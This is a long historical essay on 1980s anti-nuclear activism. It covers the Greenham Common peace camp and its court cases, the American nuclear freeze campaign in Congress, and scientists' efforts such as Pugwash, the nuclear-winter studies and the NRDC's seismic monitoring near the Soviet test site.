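When the US Air Force arrived in 1951, Newbury's Conservative MP presented a petition with more than 10,000 signatures against the loss of the common. By the 1980s local anger had turned on the camp. Michael McNair-Wilson, then the town's Conservative MP, called it "an environmental eyesore". The chairman of the council's recreation committee pointed out that the council had removed Gypsies from the common and could not treat other trespassers differently. The point about equal treatment was reasonable, though the tents occupied very little land compared with the base, which had taken over some 900 acres of common land.

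Some local shops and cafés refused to serve the women. Ratepayers Against the Greenham Encampments, or RAGE, campaigned to have them removed. The group got a lot of attention, but Moores (2014), in *Opposition to the Greenham Women's Peace Camps*, found that it struggled to win over either the local Conservative Party or the town. Some of the opposition was violent. Attackers drove cars through the camp while women slept, and one night two people beat Hazel Rennie, a grandmother in her fifties, and broke some of her ribs. Other residents brought food, offered baths or helped with legal research.

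The national newspapers first ignored the camp, then mocked it. *Voices from a feminist antinuclear encampment* (Physics Today, 2024) quotes the historian Anna Feigenbaum, who wrote that the tabloids typically portrayed the women as "man-hating lesbians" living in filth. Some of the women were openly lesbian, but that had no bearing on whether the missiles made Britain safer. The women started a newsletter to give their own account. In 1986 McNair-Wilson read a *Private Eye* parody of the camp to Parliament and called it "a remarkably accurate summing up".

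Coverage dropped sharply after the eviction of April 1984. Some of the women suspected that the government had issued a D-notice, an official request that editors withhold a story for security reasons. Titcombe does not settle whether it had. A simpler explanation is that editors thought the story was over because the missiles had arrived and the crowds had stopped coming.

### Following the convoys

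The Americans took a convoy of launchers out about once a month, usually at night and often to Salisbury Plain, to practise hiding the missiles in the countryside. In 1984 the Greenham women and supporters across southern England formed Cruisewatch to follow the convoys.

Women at the gates looked for signs that a convoy was about to leave. One sign came from Newbury, where an American officer's wife always washed her husband's best uniform a few days before an exercise. The women then alerted supporters through a telephone tree, in which each person who got a call rang several others. Jean Kaye, a primary school teacher in her late fifties, trailed the launchers in her small car and radioed their position under the name "Pankhurst". Others waited along the route with banners, paint and bags of pink dough, and a few climbed onto the vehicles.

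Cruisewatch members say that no convoy ever got out unseen. This is plausible, since every exercise started from a base with protesters camped at the gates. Their success in peacetime is weaker evidence of what would have happened in wartime, when the police could have closed the roads and arrested the watchers. But the women reasonably argued that if they could find a launcher and hit it with paint, Soviet agents might have been able to find one and attack it with weapons.

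Protesting at Greenham Common was dangerous. In 1985 an American military vehicle hit the protester Ann Harrower on a road near the base and badly injured her leg. The Greenham women said the driver had swerved towards her, while the Ministry of Defence said she had thrown herself between two vehicles. The missile unit's end-of-year letter to staff listed "we hit one peacewoman with a vehicle" among its achievements. The MP Paddy Ashdown complained to the home secretary about the letter. The police investigated but did not prosecute the driver.

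### Trials as a platform

Women at Greenham often refused to promise good behaviour and went to prison instead, as Russell had in 1961. They used hearings to argue about nuclear weapons in front of reporters. In February 1983, when the council applied to the High Court to evict some named women, 400 others submitted sworn statements that Greenham was their home too, and the court adjourned. That August the Ministry of Defence dropped charges against seven women who had painted peace symbols on a secret American spy plane, to avoid the publicity of a trial.

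On 9 November 1983 thirteen of the women, their children and two members of Congress sued President Reagan in New York. They argued that the missiles would make nuclear war more likely because the United States would be better able to use nuclear weapons first, and the Soviet Union would have a reason to destroy the missiles before anyone could fire them. They also warned of accidents. For these reasons, they said, deploying the missiles violated international law and the US Constitution.

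The women asked for an emergency order to keep the missiles out. The judge refused, partly because a newspaper article the women had submitted reported that deployment was two weeks away. The missiles arrived five days later. In July 1984, District Judge Edelstein dismissed *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan* (1984). He rejected the government's argument that the Constitution left the whole question to the president. But to rule for the women, he would have had to decide whether the missiles made war more or less likely, and he found that courts were "simply incapable" of that. An appeal failed in February 1985. According to Lacuna, the women had expected to lose and cared more about the political act of making the case.

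The women had much more success in the British courts, with an argument about rights to gravel and grazing. In April 1985 the defence secretary brought in by-laws that made it a crime to enter the base without permission. By March 1990 the police had made 2,448 arrests under them, which led to 812 convictions. Two of the women, Jean Hutchinson and Georgina Smith, appealed against their convictions.

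In *DPP v Hutchinson* (1990), the House of Lords ruled that the minister had exceeded his powers in making the by-laws that kept the public out of the Greenham base. The Military Lands Act of 1892, under which he made them, let him keep people off military land but not interfere with "rights of common", which are old rights to use land that belongs to someone else. At Greenham and a neighbouring common, 62 local people still had registered rights to dig gravel, gather wood and graze 90 animals, partly on land inside the fence, and the by-laws shut them out along with everybody else.

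Neither Hutchinson nor Smith had such rights. The prosecution therefore argued that the court should treat the by-laws as exempting commoners and apply them to everyone else, and a lower court agreed. The Law Lords unanimously rejected this argument on 12 July 1990, holding that a court could uphold part of an invalid law in this way only if the law's purpose and effect stayed essentially the same. By-laws that let commoners and their animals wander around a nuclear base could not keep it secure, so they would be a completely different law. The ban on entry was therefore invalid for everyone.

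The ministry had no good excuse for the mistake, since five sets of military by-laws made between 1976 and 1980 had carefully protected common rights. According to Navickas, the ruling also ended the cases of about a thousand people still waiting for a hearing. *Breaking the Bylaws* (Dido, 1991), in the camp newsletter, describes how the women had spent the weeks before the judgment trying to break every by-law while they still could.

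The victory had nothing to do with the legality of nuclear weapons, and the missiles were already leaving. The government then began to abolish the common rights over part of the land. Estates Gazette's *Howse v Newbury District Council* records that a later challenge by a camp resident failed.

### The split and the end

In 1987 the camp split. That summer women at Yellow Gate publicly condemned the behaviour of other women at a congress in Moscow. In August Cruisewatch stopped communicating with Yellow Gate, and by the end of September three of the other gates had disowned it. Some of the women blamed racism. Others accused an outside group, Wages for Housework, of trying to impose a command structure on the camp. Black feminists had already complained of feeling out of place among mostly white, educated women, so the charge of racism had some basis. Many of those involved are now vague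 about the causes, though the hurt has lasted. The camp had no agreed way to settle the quarrel, and the two sides never reconciled.

The superpowers signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. Soviet inspectors visited Greenham in 1988, and the first missiles left on 1 August 1989. Four days later Helen Thomas, a young Welsh woman living at Yellow Gate, died there in a traffic accident. The last missiles left in March 1991, and the US Air Force left the following year.

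A few women stayed on to protest against Britain's own nuclear weapons and to see the land reopened to the public. The fence came down in 1997, after the district council acquired the common. The last residents closed Yellow Gate on 5 September 2000, nineteen years to the day after the marchers arrived.

### What difference did the camp make?

The camp had little effect on the base's daily operations. Early in 1984, after the silo dance and the mass fence-cutting, lawyers at the Department of Transport noted that the protests had not disrupted the base. They were looking for legal grounds to evict the women, so they had no reason to play down the trouble. The missiles had also arrived on time. But policing the camp cost several million pounds a year, and the convoys could no longer practise hiding without being watched.

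The effect on public opinion is harder to judge. Most British people already opposed cruise missiles before the camp existed, so it cannot have created that majority, and Thatcher won the 1983 election anyway. The camp did keep the missiles in the news for about two years. Titcombe thinks it both intensified and polarised the debate. She cites a paper by the historian Kyle Harvey on a similar women's camp in New York State, which concluded that "feminist radicalism turned off many potential supporters". The same may well have happened at Greenham after 1983, when the crowds shrank and the press became more hostile. But a women-only event there had drawn 30,000 people on a cold Sunday in December 1982. The camp was probably better at turning opponents of the missiles into activists than at persuading people who supported them.

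The Greenham Common camp also inspired peace camps at the Faslane submarine base in Scotland and at NATO bases in Sicily, West Germany, the Netherlands and the United States (Johnson 2023, *Date with history*).

The clearest effect was on the women themselves. "I became myself at Greenham," Hazel Rennie said thirty years later. Johnson went on to found an institute for disarmament diplomacy and to lobby governments for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Jean Kaye spent much of her retirement helping refugees in Oxford to get an education. People who look back on a protest with pride are more likely to give interviews about it, though Titcombe sought out some who had left disappointed. Their time at the camp also led to prison sentences, injuries or strained families for many of the women. Even so, many learned there how to speak in public, deal with the press and argue in court, and they kept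 using those skills in other campaigns long after the missiles had gone.

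## What did the American freeze campaign achieve in Washington?

The United States never adopted a nuclear freeze, and President Reagan opposed it throughout. The campaign won nearly all the local and state votes it fought, and in May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, though by then its meaning was in dispute. Congress did more to restrain Reagan's nuclear programme through its control of spending, especially by halving the number of MX missiles he wanted, but the campaign can claim only part of the credit for that.

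### Randall Forsberg's proposal

Randall Forsberg came to arms control by accident. She had married a Swede, and in 1968 she found work as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that the 1963 talks on a complete test ban had stalled because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets would allow only three. "Why not compromise on five?" she wondered, according to the historian Bradford Martin in Macmillan's *Calling to Halt*.

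By 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* describes how Forsberg urged them that December to demand that both countries stop. If they did, she said, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". In April 1980 her small institute and three of the groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race".

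The Call asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and to stop adding missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them. Reductions would follow once the build-up had stopped. Forsberg wrote that the two countries had about 50,000 nuclear weapons between them and planned to build 20,000 more.

Anyone could understand a freeze, whereas earlier treaties had set ceilings on particular kinds of launcher, and only specialists could judge whether those were fair. Opponents also couldn't call it surrender, the standard reply to unilateralists in Britain, because the Soviet Union would have to stop too. The proposal suited a public that feared both the weapons and the Russians. Claudia Kemper, in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, cites polls in which more than 80 per cent of Americans wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, 85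 per cent thought the Soviet Union hostile and untrustworthy, and 82 per cent opposed disarming alone.

Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class", and its organisers put the headquarters in St Louis, far from the peace groups of the East Coast. Early supporters included William Colby, a former CIA director, and Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the 1963 test ban.

The Call also promised large savings. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) calculated that a freeze would affect at least $14.5 billion of the 1983 military budget request. Forecasts of that year's federal deficit ran from $102 billion to $182 billion, so a freeze would have helped reduce it, but by much less than some supporters hoped.

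### From town meetings to Central Park

The freeze had its first test in November 1980, sooner than Forsberg's allies wanted. Local activists in western Massachusetts put it on the ballot, and it won in 59 of 62 towns on the day Reagan won the presidency. Randy Kehler, who had helped run that campaign, became the national coordinator.

Residents of New England towns vote on local business at yearly meetings. In March 1982, 180 town meetings in Vermont considered the freeze, and 159 supported it. Cornwall's agenda also included a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a car park. A retired army colonel thought it "pretty silly for us to be advising the country on foreign policy", and Northfield rejected the motion by one vote. The votes had no legal force, but they gave members of Congress evidence that their own constituents wanted a freeze.

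On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, demonstrators marched from the UN building in New York to Central Park. Martin puts the crowd at about 750,000, while Wittner says nearly a million. By either count, it was the largest political rally the country had seen. The campaign also delivered petitions with 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the UN.

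In California, Nick and Jo Seidita, a couple who had heard about the Massachusetts vote, started a campaign for a statewide referendum. State law did not allow a vote on national policy, so they proposed a measure that would require the governor to write to the president in favour of a freeze. Volunteers collected more than 700,000 signatures, about twice as many as they needed. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman who paid for much of the campaign, insisted on adding a promise of verification. He also removed a clause about spending the savings on social needs, because polls suggested it might lose the measure nearly 10 per cent of the vote. The measure passed by 52 per cent to 48, so removing the clause may well have saved it.

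That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and nine approved it. Wittner also counts votes in the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, with only three local defeats. Lowenthal and Freedman give a smaller total for November, 25 wins in 28 places, but a similar success rate. About 18 million people voted, and 60 per cent of them supported a freeze.

The White House took the campaign seriously. Wittner quotes David Gergen, the White House communications director, who recalled that many officials saw the campaign as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's military plans. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who travelled the country speaking against it. When reporters asked Reagan for evidence that the Soviets were manipulating the campaign, he cited two articles in *Reader's Digest*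 and a report by a congressional committee, whose chairman rejected the charge.

### The case against a freeze

The day after the November vote, Jeffrey Barlow set out the main objections in the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982). He argued first that the Soviet Union was ahead, so a freeze would make its lead permanent. His figures for long-range forces show why people could disagree about this:

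| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missile launchers | 1,052 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 520 | 989 |
| Total weight the missiles could carry | 3.3 million lb | 12.0 million lb |
| Warheads | about 9,000 | about 7,500 |

The Soviets had more launchers and much bigger missiles, but the Americans had more warheads, which are what destroy targets. Supporters of the freeze called this rough parity. Barlow's side worried about a "window of vulnerability", in which large Soviet missiles with several warheads each might destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. The president could still retaliate with bombers and submarines, but submarine missiles were too inaccurate to hit protected military targets. He would have to attack Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets could then destroy American ones.

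Supporters replied that no Soviet leader would gamble on an American president doing nothing with thousands of surviving warheads. They also thought the new weapons would make matters worse, because if both sides had missiles accurate enough to destroy silos, each would have a reason to fire early in a crisis. Forsberg warned in the Call of "hairtrigger readiness". This was her side's best argument, because a freeze would have stopped the most accurate new missiles before either country finished deploying them.

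The age of the weapons was a more awkward problem. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that American weapons would wear out first under a freeze because the Soviets had modernised more recently. A freeze was also awkward in Europe because, like the END appeal of 1980, it would have stopped NATO's new missiles without removing the Soviet SS-20s. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed his own freeze that May. This showed there was somebody to negotiate with, but it also made Reagan's supporters more suspicious.

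The second objection concerned cheating. Satellites could count silos and submarines and observe full missile tests, but they could not show how many warheads a missile carried inside its nose cone or whether a factory was making a few extra missiles. Herbert Scoville, the president of the Arms Control Association, replied that a total ban was easier to check than a ceiling, because any new missile would be a violation and inspectors would not have to decide whether it exceeded the limit.

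Scoville was right that testing and deployment could be detected. Secret work on components was harder to detect, but a government that could not test a whole weapon would have less confidence in it. Production was the weak point because checking it properly would have required inspectors inside Soviet factories, which Moscow had long resisted. Barlow reasonably asked why the freeze resolutions did not demand such inspections.

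Barlow's third objection was that a freeze would remove the Soviets' reason to bargain. In 1972, he argued, they had accepted limits on missile defences in order to stop a more advanced American system, and they had agreed to talk about intermediate-range missiles only after NATO decided to deploy its own. Critics of "bargaining chips" answered that governments grow attached to new weapons and seldom trade them away. The United States had kept multiple warheads, in which it led, out of the 1972 agreement. The Soviets then built their own, which created the window of vulnerability that Barlow's side now feared. A freeze in 1970 might have served American security better than the multiple warheads did. Even so, an offer to cancel a weapon can have some bargaining value, and a freeze would have given that up at the start.

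Many voters shared these doubts. Martin cites a *New York Times*/CBS poll in which 72 per cent supported a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed for a freeze that would preserve a Soviet advantage.

### The votes in Congress

Representative Edward Markey introduced a freeze resolution in the House in February 1982. Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced one in the Senate in March. Reagan supported a rival version, under which both sides would cut their forces to equal levels before freezing them. Campaigners called this the "phony freeze" because it let both countries go on building weapons while they negotiated. On 5 August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace the campaign's version with one like Reagan's, then passed the new version by 273 to 125.

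Supporters of the freeze gained 26 votes in the House in the November elections, but the next debate still lasted from March to May 1983. Illinois Periodicals Online reported that Robert Michel, the Republican leader, complained that grasping the resolution was "like trying to embrace 50 pounds of jello". His complaint was fair, given the exceptions that members added, which the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983) lists. The United States could go on modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. It could also replace old weapons with new ones of the same type and send the missiles to Europe as planned. Under another amendment, a freeze would lapse if reductions did not follow within a set time.

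The House passed the resolution on 4 May by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* described it as non-binding and largely symbolic. Reagan said in a statement the next day that the resolution was "greatly improved" but that he still could not responsibly support it (Reagan Library, 1983).

When Kennedy tried to attach a freeze to another bill on 31 October 1983, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 58 to 40 to set his amendment aside, The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983) reported. He tried again in October 1984, with a bill on the national debt, and lost 55 to 42, according to Voteview. Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed a freeze, and overriding him would have taken two-thirds of both houses, far more support than the campaign ever had in the Senate.

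### Missiles, money and tests

Congress had more power over the budget, where its main target was the MX, a large new land-based missile with ten warheads. The MX was supposed to solve the problem of vulnerable silos, but nobody could find a convincing place to put it. In March 1982 a Senate subcommittee voted 9 to 0 to withhold money for building it until the administration chose a site. Lowenthal and Freedman stress that this opposition had nothing to do with the freeze. Several senators opposed the MX because they thought it was a bad weapon.

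In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos and developing a smaller missile with one warhead, while pursuing arms control. Some moderate Democrats agreed to support the MX if Reagan became more flexible in the talks on long-range weapons. On 24 May, twenty days after passing the freeze resolution, the House backed the commission's plan, and Reagan thanked members of both parties in a statement. That October he adopted a version of the "build-down", under which each side would scrap more than one old warhead for every new one it deployed.

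Members could therefore vote for the freeze to please the campaign and for the MX to avoid looking weak. But in 1984 Congress withheld money for the next batch of missiles until both houses had voted again the following spring. Reagan won those votes in March 1985 by arguing that a refusal would weaken his negotiators, who had just returned to Geneva. Later that year Congress limited the MX to 50 missiles in silos, half of what he had asked for. The freeze campaign had lobbied hard against the MX and made it safer for members to oppose it, but the missile's defects probably mattered at least as much.

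Congress also pressed for limits on weapons testing. In his 1987 article *Peace Community Is Now a Force*, Tirman describes how the House approved five arms control measures in 1986, including limits on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and tests of anti-satellite weapons. The Senate also accepted the anti-satellite limits. The House measure on nuclear tests would have stopped all but the smallest for a year if the Soviets did the same, but Democratic leaders dropped it that October, when Reagan said it would limit his freedom to negotiate at his coming summit with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

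Tirman argues that politicians would not have defied a popular president unless their constituents wanted them to. He ran a foundation for peace work, which gave him a motive to believe this, but the argument is plausible. Like Forsberg's proposal, the test limits had each side stop only as long as the other did, and they were much easier to verify than a complete freeze.

### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas City and nearby Lawrence. About 100 million Americans watched it. Freeze groups used it to recruit, and those in Oklahoma arranged their own screenings. The administration was worried enough to send Secretary of State George Shultz to answer questions on ABC immediately afterwards.

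Surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in opinions about nuclear policy. Support for a freeze averaged 72 per cent in five polls during 1983, almost the same as in 1982, so there were few people left for the film to convert. The film also showed what a nuclear war would do without showing how to prevent one, so supporters of deterrence could also say that it proved their case. The Senate had rejected the freeze three weeks earlier, and Kennedy gained only two more votes for it by the following autumn. Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and found it depressing, but he continued to oppose the freeze.

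### Why the campaign faded

Forsberg and a colleague had planned to win over peace groups first, then large national organisations, then the general public, and to enter electoral politics last, around 1984. Politicians took up the freeze two years early. The political scientist David Meyer argued in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) that the demand lost its substance as it moved into party politics. Democrats wanted an issue to use against Reagan, while the campaign wanted a freeze whoever was president. Once members of Congress were writing the resolutions, the campaign could no longer decide what "freeze" meant.

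The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 of the 50 states, and the freeze campaign had no other plan of comparable size. Reagan had also offered a popular answer to the fear of nuclear war in March 1983, during the House debate on the freeze, when he proposed a defence, nicknamed "Star Wars" by critics, that would shoot down missiles in flight. The technology did not exist, but the proposal let him promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete without stopping his build-up. Press coverage of the movement fell quickly after 1983.

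Martin thinks the campaign needed a militant wing to make its moderates look safer to deal with. The British experience counts against this, because the missiles arrived at Greenham Common despite the women's militant protest there.

Wittner judges the campaign far more favourably. He points out that Reagan began saying in April 1982, soon after the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner argues that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s, because the superpowers had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. The change in Reagan's language is good evidence of pressure. The claim about the early 1990s goes too far, because the United States began putting the Trident II, a new and more accurate missile, on its submarines in 1990 and continued for years. It did stop making new warheads around the same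 time, but largely because the factory that made their plutonium cores had serious safety and pollution problems.

Meyer's account fits what happened in Congress better, though it puts too much of the blame on politicians. Most Americans wanted a freeze only if the two sides were equal and the Soviets could not cheat. Willens had already rewritten the California measure with these voters in mind, and the House added exceptions that appealed to the same doubts. A stricter resolution would have been clearer, but one had failed by two votes in 1982 and another might have failed too.

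In 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, the group that had campaigned against fallout thirty years earlier. In an interview that November, Forsberg said the freeze campaign's lasting effect had been to move activists away from public protest and towards long-term education, according to the summary of WGBH's *Interview with Randall Forsberg, 1987* (1987).

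## How did scientists and doctors reach the leaders of both superpowers?

While the movements of the 1950s and 1980s held mass protests, small groups of scientists and doctors tried to change nuclear policy through private talks. They had the most influence in Moscow, where some of the colleagues they met also advised the Soviet leaders. In 1986 these contacts allowed an American environmental group to put seismometers, which record ground vibrations, near the main Soviet nuclear test site. In Washington, scientists in the 1980s usually had more influence on Congress than on the president.

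### Pugwash and missile defence

According to British Pugwash (2025), the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued at the 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, that his country should have missile defences. American scientists thought this would backfire. The cheapest way to counter a missile defence is to build more warheads, so both arsenals would grow. Defences would also make a first strike more tempting in a crisis.

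There is good evidence that the Americans changed Millionshchikov's mind. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, describes him as deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year. Two Americans who knew him credited the informal meetings in between. In *Arms control physics* (Physics Today, 1989), the physicist Frank von Hippel says that Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, then helped persuade their government. The Americans also had access to their own government. In *How They Ended an Arms Race* (Peace Magazine, 2025), the physicist Richard Garwin recalls talking to Henry Kissinger in his office before trips to Moscow.

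The scientists' influence on the Soviet leaders is harder to show. In June 1967 Robert McNamara put the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily rejected it. Five years later Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two small defended areas. Soviet scientists may have persuaded the leaders in the meantime. But Soviet engineers had also struggled to build a defence that worked, so the leaders may have given up a system they no longer expected to have. Rani considers these explanations about equally likely, and hardly any record survives of what the scientists told the leaders.

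Pugwash scientists have claimed much more. Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* reports that in 1972 Millionshchikov credited the conferences with proposals used in half a dozen treaties, including the 1963 test ban. British Pugwash also traces that treaty partly to a 1962 Pugwash idea for "black boxes", sealed seismic instruments that would monitor a country from inside. This link is doubtful, because the boxes were meant to detect underground tests, which the treaty allowed.

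### Common security and the Kremlin's cardiologist

The Swedish politician Olof Palme brought together an independent commission of 17 members from East, West and the developing world. The Christian Science Monitor's *Finally, a little optimism on nuclear arms reductions* reported that they included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, an expert on the United States who sat on the Soviet Central Committee. Palme presented the commission's findings to the United Nations on 23 June 1982, eleven days after the march to Central Park.

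The commission's main idea was "common security". SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985) explains that no country can make itself secure for long through its own military decisions, because its adversaries react to them. Arbatov could take this idea directly to the Soviet leadership. In February 1986 Gorbachev told the Communist Party congress that security between the superpowers could only be mutual. The commission probably influenced his language, but it is difficult to name a decision that followed from it, since accepting common security did not settle which weapons to give up.

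Bernard Lown, a cardiologist at Harvard, describes in his memoir, *Prescription for Survival*, how his colleague James Muller pressed him to write to Evgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist, about starting a joint organisation. Chazov treated the Soviet leaders, so he could speak to them without going through a ministry. In 1980 the doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). They argued that medicine could do almost nothing after a nuclear attack because most hospitals and doctors would be gone. In 1982 Soviet television broadcast a discussion in which American and Soviet doctors explained this to a public that had heard little about it.

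In June 1984 Lown proposed that one superpower stop nuclear tests and invite the other to follow. Gorbachev did this fourteen months later, and IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn. Critics of the award, including Chancellor Kohl, pointed out that Chazov had signed a 1973 letter attacking the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. Lown had accepted an awkward compromise, since a Soviet doctor who defended Sakharov would not have had Chazov's access to Soviet leaders. In his 1987 book *Perestroika*, Gorbachev wrote of IPPNW that "no serious politician has the right to disregard their conclusions" (quoted in Scarry 2015). He had reason to flatter a sympathetic Western audience, so his praise does not prove that the doctors gave him the idea of stopping tests.

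### Nuclear winter

In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published a study in *Science* of how smoke from burning cities would affect the climate. Soot high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight before it can warm the ground. They estimated that after a large nuclear war, temperatures in the middle of the continents could fall to between −15 and −25 °C, even in summer. Harvests would fail in countries that no bomb had hit. Soviet scientists soon reported similar results, but they had adapted an American climate model and used similar assumptions about the smoke, so their work was not a fully independent check.

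The first calculations of nuclear winter treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and left out the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten food supplies. In 1990 Turco, Sagan and their colleagues revised their estimates to an average summer cooling of 10 to 20 °C over land in the northern mid-latitudes. Since 2007, studies with modern climate models have again found severe cooling that lasts for years. Scientists still disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the air.

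Reagan mentioned the scientists' warnings in an interview in February 1985, but the Pentagon told Congress the next month that the warnings strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. They seem to have had more influence in Moscow. Gorbachev said in 2000 that the models had been "a great stimulus to us". Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, quotes a similar recollection from Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister. Both men were speaking long afterwards, when saying they had listened to scientists made them look good.

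### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

The dispute over underground tests had blocked a complete test ban since 1958. An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, producing strong compression waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, producing relatively strong shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side and arrive later. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart from thousands of kilometres away if the event is large. A small bomb is harder to identify because its signal may disappear in background noise or behind a real earthquake.

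A country could also cheat by exploding a bomb in a huge cavern, where the air would cushion the blow to the rock. Opponents of a test ban claimed that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. In their first-hand account, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026) call that figure exaggerated. They also describe how higher frequencies can reveal small explosions. In September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan at about the same time as a distant earthquake. The earthquake dominated the record at 1.2 to 3.2 vibrations a second, but the bomb stood out as a sharp spike at 3.2 to 5.2 vibrations a second.

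High-frequency seismic waves fade with distance, so the best way to detect small nuclear tests was to put sensitive instruments inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow had always resisted.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The Reagan administration refused to join him, partly on the grounds that it could not verify that the Soviets had stopped.

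That October, on a bus in Copenhagen, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov told von Hippel that a private organisation might do the checking. Luckily for the Americans, Velikhov had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and become one of his close advisers. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel says of Velikhov and his colleagues in Kurokawa and von Hippel's interview *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (2021). Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, had been developing a similar plan. He had first thought of monitoring only the Nevada test site but decided that donors would find this one-sided.

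Cochran presented his plan at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Six days later Velikhov had the Soviet government's approval in principle and signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman for the two sides to run three stations around each country's main test site. Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and that the US government issued an export licence in little more than a week. The first station began work at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, and by the end of August there were three, each about 200 km from the test site.

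According to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010), the Soviet military strongly opposed the project. To satisfy the generals, the agreement required the Americans to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed. The CPSU Central Committee gave formal permission in *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), which is dated the day the first station opened. The committee also ordered the party's propaganda department to arrange a *Pravda* interview with Velikhov and a television report. One of the American seismologists said in the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that he strongly suspected the Soviets had more than scientific motives, but he thought the experiments were valuable anyway.

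### What the stations showed

The team began with instruments on the surface and later lowered better ones into boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, away from the noise of wind and traffic. NRDC (1986) expected these to detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. Cochran cited a study that calculated that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if the Soviets tested in caverns. The study assumed quiet sites and rock that carried high frequencies well, and the first recordings from Kazakhstan fitted both assumptions.

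The recordings were also relevant to an American accusation that the Soviets had probably broken a 1974 treaty limiting tests to 150 kilotons. Seismologists estimate a bomb's power from the magnitude of its seismic waves. The rock deep below Nevada absorbs more of the waves' energy than the rock below Kazakhstan, so from far away a Soviet bomb looks bigger than an American one of the same power. A tenfold increase in power adds roughly 0.75 to the magnitude. An analyst who overlooked a magnitude difference of 0.3 between the two sites would overestimate Soviet bombs by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and mistake a legal test of 100 kilotons for an illegal one of 250.

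The stations made it possible to measure the difference. Seismic waves lose as much energy travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as they do in the other direction, and the US government knew how powerful its own bombs were. Scientists could therefore use recordings of American tests, made in Kazakhstan, to correct estimates of how powerful Soviet tests were. Cochran said the early data were consistent with Soviet compliance, though other research had already undermined the accusation of violations.

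Three stations around one test site could not rule out Soviet tests elsewhere. They recorded no Soviet nuclear tests, since they opened during the moratorium and had to shut down for each test after it ended. They mattered more politically, because American officials had said for nearly thirty years that Moscow would never allow proper monitoring on its soil, and now Americans were doing it.

### The moratorium and Congress

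The stations may help to explain why Gorbachev did not resume testing sooner, but not why he stopped, since he had done so eleven months before the first one opened. By the spring of 1986 he was under pressure at home to resume, and the moratorium was due to expire on 6 August. In mid-July about 120 scientists met in Moscow to discuss how to keep it going (Fawcett, Forer and colleagues, 1986, *A 'New Way of Thinking' in the Soviet Union*), and some of them then saw Gorbachev. On 18 August he extended the halt to the end of the year. The Chernobyl disaster in April had probably influenced him too, according to the political scientist Matthew Evangelista in *The paradox of state strength* (1995).

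Reagan still refused to stop American tests, and the Soviet Union resumed its own on 26 February 1987. The project had more effect on Congress. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on the test limits that the House passed in August 1986. Cochran recalls in Peace Magazine that moderate Democrats came to support the limits after he told them what the Soviets had allowed. Congress took another six years to force a halt to American testing.

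### Hard to enter, quick to act

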